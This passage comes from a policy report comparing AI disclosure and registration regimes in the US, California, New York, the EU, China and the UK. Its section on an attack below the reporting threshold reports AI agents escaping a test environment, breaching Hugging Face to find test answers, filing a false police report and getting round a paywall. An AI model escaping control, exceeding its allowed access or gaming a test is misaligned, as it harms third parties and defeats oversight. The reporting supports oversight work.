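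Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and how they secured the weights. Finally, they had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, noted in 2024 that the reporting threshold was higher than the computation used to train any existing model.

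The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry and keep it confidential. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Companies would have told the department each quarter whether they expected to cross a threshold within six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

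The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results, and Commerce ran a pilot survey that year. Neither published the responses or named the companies that submitted them. There is no public evidence that the reports changed how anyone trained a model, though this may be because so few models were near the reporting threshold in those 15 months.

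### California's public plans and confidential reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Filing | Deadline | Who can read it |
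|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Report on a new model | By the time of release | Anyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company (large developers) | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
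| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |

A framework must explain which capabilities the developer would consider a catastrophic risk and what it would do about them. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, the framework must also describe how the company governs itself and protects the weights of unreleased models. The report on each model covers its uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside testers' role. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document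 that many of them already published with a new model. Leading developers also had safety frameworks before the law, so the existence of these frameworks is weak evidence of what SB 53 achieved.

Officials may learn more new information from the summaries on internal use, because these can cover models the company hasn't announced. An incident report contains much less, requiring only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public can't obtain it through a records request, and even lawmakers may get a redacted version, CalMatters (2025) reported.

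Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

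### An outside check on OpenAI's framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, checked OpenAI's documents on three later releases and found no tiers. It accused the company of at least three violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

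OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated the cyber abilities of one of them, GPT-6 Astra, "critical". The complaint about cyberattacks may therefore be partly about labels. The complaint about loss of control is stronger, because the older policy does not assess that risk. If California agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation per release, it could fine OpenAI at most $3 million.

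The group needed only public documents to make its complaint. Nobody outside government could make such a complaint about the confidential summaries on internal use. OpenAI was open to this complaint because it had made a specific promise. It is much harder to show that a developer broke its framework if the framework only promises "appropriate" testing, so a rule that holds companies to their published frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones.

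### A cyberattack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

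Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other events count if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it, even in confidence.

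A wider definition alone would not have been enough. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful one.

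California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had voluntarily published about a third of the incidents it knew of. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. That figure isn't comparable with the incident counts, because one incident can affect several organisations.

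The gap between 27 and 80 is the best available evidence of how much more officials can learn than a frontier developer chooses to publish. However, it came from an investigation of one company after a scandal. A routine filing might have produced a smaller number, particularly if nobody had the power or time to question it.

Other developers have had incidents too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against five developers, describes an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Neither incident seems likely to have hurt anyone.

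Both lawsuits rely on California's unfair-competition law, and the state's lawsuit also claims public nuisance. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged violations. It appears to have fined nobody under SB 53 itself, though the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly.

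Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish annual anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed. No official count existed in early December 2026. If the office applies the same narrow definition throughout, its first report could show few or no incidents for a year in which one company admitted to more than 80.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law's filing duties probably had little to do with this change, since the request came a month after a very public attack that the law had not covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also urges California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

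Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not clearly protect those who go to an outside evaluator. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information, allegedly by sharing it with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been the company's contact for the groups reviewing the Hugging Face attack.

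### New York's law and the threat of a federal override

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

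New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The frameworks and model reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the incident reports have the same four fields. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

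The bigger difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law and receive the filings. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that identifies them and their owners, so New York will have a register of companies as well as a place to send reports. The department can also write its own rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail without a new law. However, a shorter deadline won't produce more reports if New York defines incidents as narrowly as California does.

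An executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might sue over the RAISE Act. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

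### Federal review in confidence and the White House Accord

The federal government has replaced the 2023 order with voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which developers give the government access to frontier models before wider release. The administration kept the framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the President to publish it. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret but wanted to see the standards and procedures.

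This arrangement is more secretive than CFIUS, which keeps its filings confidential but publishes its rules, deadlines and yearly totals. A developer outside the arrangement can't find out what officials would expect of its model. The signatories worried that this secrecy would favour the largest companies, and that Congress would write AI legislation without knowing how the existing review worked.

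On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls and hire an outside auditor to assess them. The internal team and the auditor both report to an independent committee of the company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

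The accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to read anything. Trump called it morally binding, and it created no new regulatory requirements. A board can act on a bad audit, but a board that ignores one faces no penalty under the accord, and outsiders may never learn that the audit was bad.

The companies later agreed on a schedule with the White House. By 31 December 2026, they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards and aim to have held a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

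### The European Union's notifications and missing list

The EU's AI Act has required companies to file information about general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Developers already selling older models have until August 2027 to comply.

| Filing | Which models | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | All general-purpose models | By release | Anyone |
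| Technical documentation | Most general-purpose models | On request | Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| Notification of systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Commission, which must publish a list |
| Safety and security report | Systemic-risk models of companies that follow the Code of Practice | Normally by release | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
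| Serious incident | Systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and national authorities |

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. There is no sign yet that the Commission has fined anyone under these provisions, but it has held the power for only four months.

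*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published the list by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell which companies have notified it or which have argued that a model above the threshold is harmless.

A list of only model and developer names would reveal few trade secrets, and it would let outsiders look for gaps. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. A researcher could compare a list like Epoch's with the official one and ask why a model was missing, much as the Oxford tracker identifies overdue drug trials.

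The training summary is public. Developers use the Commission's template to state which large public datasets they used, and whether they used licensed material, users' data or text that another AI produced. They also list the websites they used most heavily, but need not list individual works. Publishers and artists have good reason to read these summaries, since they might sue or demand payment. Nobody appears to have measured whether publication has changed which data developers use.

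The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and describe their tests, protective measures and outside evaluators. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for every new frontier model.

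The two laws may still reinforce each other. OpenAI's framework uses the four risk categories that signatories to the Code must assess, and OpenAI says the document explains how its practices match specific regulatory requirements. The loss-of-control category seems to have come from the Code, while SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework and follow it. Without a public framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's releases against.

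The Code also defines serious incidents more broadly than California does. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer should report it within five days, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could well qualify, though it is less clear whether the duty applies to an experimental model the company has not yet sold in Europe. The Commission has not published a count of the reports it receives.

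### What outsiders can already estimate

When a developer doesn't disclose the size of a training run, outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run, and the share of their capacity used. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run lasts 60 days at 30% of capacity, it takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If it lasts 120 days at 50%, it takes 5.2 × 10²⁶. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three, but both are above California's threshold of 10²⁶. With 25,000 chips, the range would be 0.4 to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and outsiders couldn't be sure whether the law applied.

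Epoch AI treats its better-documented estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of about three, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about thirty. Researchers can use these estimates to identify the largest training runs, but not to detect bunching just below a threshold. Hugger could count multinationals with revenue just below €750 million because companies publish their revenue to the nearest million or so. Outside researchers can't distinguish a training run of 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations from one of 1.05 × 10²⁶, so if developers are already trimming their training to avoid SB 53, these researchers couldn't show it.

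Outsiders have much less evidence about most of the other facts in these filings. They can test a model once it is released, but they can't determine how well a company guards its weights, what its staff do with unreleased models or how often it loses control of them. Some victims will notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, but may not know which company's model was responsible.

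## Registers of AI systems in use in the EU, China and the public sector

Frontier developers file facts about models, but one model may be used to mark essays, rank job applicants and help police search photographs. Registers of AI systems in use cover those applications. An EU law creates a large register that isn't open yet. China has run a register since 2022, and several governments publish lists of the algorithms their own offices use.

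### Who must register in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes many systems as high-risk because they are meant for a listed sensitive use, such as choosing students, ranking job applicants, scoring credit or assessing asylum claims. *Article 49*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to register itself and the system in an EU database first. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead. AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety part of a product, such as a lift, does not have to be registered, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a prototype of the database.

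Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register. They link to the provider's entry and add their own name and summaries of two assessments, one of the system's effect on fundamental rights and the other of its effect on personal data. Private users don't have to register but may do so voluntarily, according to a recital to the law reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Suppose a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same program for ranking job applicants. Anyone will be able to find out that the council uses it. A separate article of the act will require the supermarket to tell its applicants that it uses such a system, but researchers won't be able to count how many employers use the program.

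The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be user-friendly, easy to navigate and machine-readable. If the Commission does this, researchers won't have to collect entries by hand, as they did with multinationals' tax reports. The entries will be short. In 2024, Convergence Analysis expected the database to serve mainly as a contact directory alongside the act's much heavier requirements.

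### Systems that providers declare not to be high-risk

A provider can decide that a system in a listed category is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that files job applications by date might qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not.

The original law required these providers to register too. In late 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty to save companies work. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a possible loophole. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), advised against it because providers would have a reason to claim undeserved exemptions and avoid public scrutiny. They also worried that organisations buying a system would find it harder to check what they were getting, as Reed Smith's *EDPB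 EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

The European Parliament and the member states restored the duty but shortened the form, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where they offer it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* preserves the wording of both deleted fields. Providers must still name the legal condition they rely on. Before the system goes on sale, they must also write a full assessment, which national authorities can request.

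The shorter form weakens public scrutiny more than official scrutiny. An authority that finds a suspicious entry can request the assessment. An outsider can spot only an obvious mismatch, such as a product whose stated purpose is ranking candidates but which its provider says does a narrow procedural task. A provider can hide such a mismatch by describing the purpose vaguely. Still, if the Commission's proposal had passed, neither authorities nor outsiders would have had a list of exempted systems.

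### A duty to register before the database exists

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these changes and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the act's high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the main obligations to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the duty to register, which is in a different part of the act.

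Providers may have been legally required to register since 2 August 2026. But *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026), published by the news site Euractiv, reported that the Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027. A provider could also argue that the duty has no effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Either way, nobody can study how the EU's register changes behaviour until it has entries.

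Many existing systems may never appear in the register. The act will not apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market when the main obligations begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendments make clear that selling one unit is enough to exempt every later copy of the same model. A company with an unfinished hiring tool therefore has a reason to sell a first copy in November 2027, before the obligations begin. Many systems will lose the exemption because providers update AI products often, but the provider first judges whether an update is significant. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 in any case.

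### The closed section for police, migration and borders

Providers and public users register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. The Commission can read all of that section. National supervisory authorities can read only their own country's part, according to the recital on the database, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

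The closed section also holds less information. The table combines the access rules with the list of fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Information | Ordinary high-risk system | System declared not high-risk | Police, migration or border system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and purpose | Public | Public | Officials only |
| Data used and operating logic | Public | Not filed | Not filed |
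| Countries where it is offered | Public | Not filed | Officials only, if high-risk |
| Declaration that it meets the law's requirements | Public | Not filed | Not filed |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not filed | Not filed |
| Condition for exemption | Does not apply | Public | Not filed |
| Name of the public body using it | Public | Not filed | Officials only, if high-risk |
| Summaries of impact assessments | Public, for public bodies | Not filed | Not filed |

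Officials will see less information in the entry for a border system than the public will see in the entry for a hiring tool. If a police supplier declares its system not high-risk, the entry won't even include the condition the supplier relies on.

The best argument for secrecy is that people could use the information to evade law enforcement. If smugglers learn that a border agency's software scores travellers partly by route, they can choose a different route. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, guidance for public bodies that publish records of their algorithms, allows them to withhold details that would prejudice law enforcement or help people game a process. Even a product name might help a determined group try to obtain the same software and look for its weaknesses.

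The argument for secrecy is much stronger for how a system works than for whether it exists. Most smugglers will already assume that border agencies score travellers, and they gain little from knowing which ministry bought the software. People affected by these systems can't choose a different police force. Someone wrongly flagged may need to know that a system exists before they can challenge it, and a lawyer or journalist can't look for a pattern of errors without knowing where officials use it. The campaign group Statewatch argues in *Automating authority* that the EU is building the infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view, and that it will reinforce discrimination.

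The danger of evasion also doesn't explain why officials with access should see so little. An entry with less detail does less damage if hackers steal it, and supervisors can demand fuller documents from the provider. But they have to decide which of many systems to ask about, and an entry without the impact assessments does little to help them choose. In the deterrence inequality, the closed section removes the pressure from outside readers (qR) and only modestly raises the chance of official detection (p).

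Elsewhere, some police and border agencies publish more. Two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, have published a record of a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. The US Department of Homeland Security lists AI tools that its immigration and border agencies use, including facial recognition. These examples make it harder to defend keeping the whole category off public registers without looking at individual systems, though they don't prove that every police tool is safe to disclose.

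### How China's filings work

China's register began with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app. The government announced the rules in 2021, and they cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company has to file its name, the service's field of use and a self-assessment of the algorithm within 10 days of launch, according to Convergence Analysis. The government later extended the duty to software that synthesises voices, images and video, and then to generative AI.

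The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the name of each algorithm, its provider, the product that uses it, a short description and a filing number. It does not publish the companies' self-assessments. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, who studied the registry for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2022, learned more about these from the instructions for companies, which included questions about what data had trained an algorithm and whether it used biometric or identity information. Researchers could not see the companies' answers.

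Generative AI services that can influence public opinion require a second, more demanding filing. A company that runs its service on its own model files with the national regulator through a local office, while one that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers only with the local office.

A technical standard that Chinese authorities issued in February 2024 required a company preparing to file to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that contradicts "core socialist values". The company then had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The public list gives none of these scores, so a reader can't tell whether a model passed barely or easily, or which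 questions it refuses.

Despite the name, a "filing" is much closer to a licence than to an entry in a database, because a company needs to satisfy the regulator to stay online. Authorities can take down a public service that has not completed the process, and are more likely to do so if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The official counts have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and the totals a year earlier are calculated from them by subtraction. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) gives the February 2026 figures. The last row adds the 72 filings and 49 registrations that the regulator announced in May, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's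 *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

These totals count successful filings, so they don't show how many services have since closed or how many companies the regulator turned away. Without the number of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the tests screen out many models or nearly every applicant eventually passes.

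### Checking a filing number

A generative AI product that is live in China must prominently display its model's name and its filing or registration number, either in the product or on its details page. A user who doubts a chatbot can look up the number on the regulator's list and check that the name and company match. The number lets people check a long official list in a minute, while they are deciding whether to use the product. Los Angeles restaurants' letter grades have the same advantage over a database of inspections, because diners can see them when deciding whether to eat there.

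App stores make the check more effective because, according to Chambers, they have to verify that a service complies before they list it. An unfiled app can therefore lose most of its potential customers without an official investigating it, just as a drug company couldn't publish an unregistered trial in a leading journal. The check is less useful for services on ordinary websites, which need no app store. A matching number also proves only that a company filed a model under that name, not that the company still runs the same version or that the version is safe.

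### What the Chinese entries reveal

Researchers can use the public entries to see which companies are active, where they are based and how fast the market is growing. Further detail depends on what officials choose to release. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* breaks down 201 models registered in the capital. Companies had developed 92 of them independently and made the other 109 by refining models already on the register, so a count of models overstates the number of separate technologies. The report also classes 121 models as general-purpose and 80 as specific to an industry, such as education or manufacturing.

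The entries can't show whether filing has made services safer. Every service of this kind has to file, so there is no unfiled group to compare with. The regulator doesn't publish the test results, so outsiders can't tell whether a company altered its model heavily to pass or filed one that already complied. Convergence Analysis regards the register as mainly a way to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social goals. If that is right, a well-enforced filing requirement may reduce criticism of the government more than it reduces fraud or dangerous advice. The tests also cover harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, but outsiders can't see how strictly officials grade the answers.

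### Public bodies that publish their own algorithms

A government that lists its own algorithms has to overcome its offices' reluctance to file. At the beginning of 2022, Britain created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form for describing how and why a public body uses a tool. It was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which bodies and tools the requirement covered.

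*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) reports that public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months. They had published only about six in the more than two years before that. The requirement clearly helped, but it wasn't enough by itself. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government promised to make registration compulsory. Most of the new records followed both that story and the detailed policy of December 2024, so the evidence can't separate their effects.

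The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. It met the target, bringing the total to 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's website. The target did not cover tools that departments had missed, or the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments, which make many of the decisions that affect individuals. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to these records and said that the rollout was continuing in phases (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). A later count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 records from 73 bodies.

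The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, but public bodies still had no general legal duty to use it when the Netherlands Court of Audit investigated in 2024. The auditors asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, of which only about 5% (some 22) were in the register. Some of the others were experiments or minor office tools, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how many important systems were missing. But a citizen relying on the register would have greatly underestimated how much AI the government had.

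A presidential order of December 2020 requires US federal agencies to compile yearly inventories of their AI, excluding national security systems. The agencies listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024, over twice as many as the year before. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had given complete information about every use they listed. The other 15 had left out required details or entered wrong ones, and a few entries were not AI.

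The three countries' totals don't show which is most open, because their registers cover different things. The American inventories include internal office tools and uses still in development. The British records, as the minister described them, cover tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. A country with 1,700 entries may be no more open than one with 136 if most of the extra entries describe software that sorts staff emails. The share of relevant tools registered is a better comparison, but measuring it requires someone to look independently for unregistered tools, as the Dutch auditors did.

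### Whether an entry has changed a system

There is no well-documented case of an entry in one of these three registers leading a public body to change or withdraw an algorithm. In at least two cases, outsiders forced a withdrawal using information from people and documents outside any register. In 2020 the British Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged it in court. In 2023 the Dutch student finance agency stopped using an algorithm that selected students for fraud checks, after journalists reported that most of the students it accused had a migrant background.

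That doesn't prove that the registers have no effect. An official who has to describe a dubious tool to the public may drop it first, leaving no entry. Filling in the form may also reveal that a department has never tested a tool for errors. To detect such effects, researchers would need to know what tools each office had before the duty began. The British government evaluated its records in March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, but it asked how well they improved public understanding and trust, not whether departments had changed any tools.

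Another difficulty, according to Tesseract Academy, is that the British government publishes its records one at a time, so a reader can study a single tool but can't easily see patterns. For example, if ten departments used software from the same supplier and each reported a small error rate, an analyst with all ten records in one table could see that the supplier's errors affected many thousands of people, which would not be clear from a single record.

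### What a register of use adds to a filing about training

Two councils could buy the same AI system, one to decide which council homes to repair first and the other to decide which families social workers should investigate. The developer's filing about training would be the same for both. It can include how much computation training took and how the developer tested the model, but not that a wrong answer will delay a repair in one town and lead to a family being investigated in the other. A good register of use states where and why a system is used, whom its decisions affect, and which office is accountable for them.

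Current registers vary in what they disclose about who uses an AI system, how they use it, and whom it affects. The British records name the public body and explain what a tool is for and how staff use its output. In the EU, the impact assessment summaries should describe the people affected, but only public authorities have to file them, and police and border agencies don't file them even in the closed section. Chinese entries name the provider of a service, but not a bank or school that uses it to make decisions about people.

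The EU's form also has no field for the underlying general-purpose model. If researchers discovered that a widely used model gives worse advice to people who write in a second language, dozens of registered products might have the same fault, but neither officials nor the public could reliably identify them from the database. They would have to ask each provider. In China, products must display the name of their model, so users and app stores can at least tell which model an app uses.

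## Who should be able to read each part of an AI register

Proposals for a national register of AI models have mostly favoured secrecy. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) suggested that developers of models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The office would keep these details confidential and not hold the model itself. Anyone who offered or used an unregistered model would break the law.

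When Hadfield and colleagues proposed a light, confidential duty to register, governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They argued that the duty would fill this gap without exposing trade secrets, and that officials would learn which companies were unwilling to meet even a modest requirement. But officials can spot a company that refuses to file only if they already know it is training a large model. If the list of developers is also secret, outsiders can't point out who is missing.

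The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues adds practical details. Hadfield co-wrote it, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the two proposals are not independent support for confidentiality. Developers would register a model before deploying it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The government could fine offenders a share of their turnover, but the main penalty would be losing customers, because businesses would have to check that any large model they use is on the register. American pharmacies must similarly check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug.

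Customers can't check whether a model is registered if the whole register is secret. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let anyone search for a model, but show only whether its developer had registered it. They expect the rule to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every user of an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. As with China's filing numbers, a match would not prove that the filing was accurate.

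They would keep the rest confidential because rivals could learn how a model works, criminals could learn from test results how to misuse it, and attackers could find out where the hardware is and who has access to it. They also expect a private register to be quicker to set up, partly because AI companies would resist it less. That is a good reason to start with a private register, but not to keep harmless fields confidential once it exists.

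Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists facts a company could disclose before a large training run, including its dates, computation, data and security, and who will test the model. Companies already have this information, so reporting it should add little work. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, to be open with the public about how they did so, and to give governments the details that were too sensitive to publish. Belfield is more sympathetic to publication than the other proposals are, but on the dates and the amount of computation concludes only that governments must weigh the public benefit against the commercial harm.

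### One training run from plan to release

Suppose a company, Northgate, plans to train a model on 200,000 chips for 90 days from 1 March. It finishes on 30 May, lets its staff use the model from June and releases it on 1 September. The table lists suggested readers for each filing and shows where the proposals differ.

| Filing and example | Who could act on it | Harm from release | Suggested access | Where the proposals differ |
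|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: Northgate, with a named contact | Customers, courts, researchers looking for missing firms | Very little, if the contact is an office | Public | McKernon and colleagues want a public search page; Hadfield and colleagues would have customers ask for proof |
| Planned start and computation: 1 March, 6 × 10²⁶ operations | Government testers, cybersecurity agencies, schools | Rivals learn about costs and likely release dates | Government at first, public when training ends | Belfield sees large benefits in publication; McKernon and colleagues would keep the computation secret |
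| Security: who can copy the model's weights, and how | Cybersecurity agencies | Thieves learn where to attack | Government-only, with a public statement of whether it meets a standard | Belfield supports a public statement; McKernon and colleagues do not propose one |
| Promised tests: two outside groups, six weeks each | Officials, journalists, the testers | Little, if the questions stay secret | Public before training | Belfield expects few objections; McKernon and colleagues would record tests confidentially |
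| Dangerous capabilities: a high score on a test of virus research skills | Health and security agencies, approved reviewers | Criminals learn what to ask for | Full results to government and reviewers, public summary at release | McKernon and colleagues would keep results secret; Belfield sees benefits in publishing expected capability levels |
| Incident: an agent breaks into a real company during a test | Victims, other developers, regulators | Copycat attacks, less candid reports | Government and victims within days, public account after repairs | McKernon and colleagues might leave incidents to a separate database |
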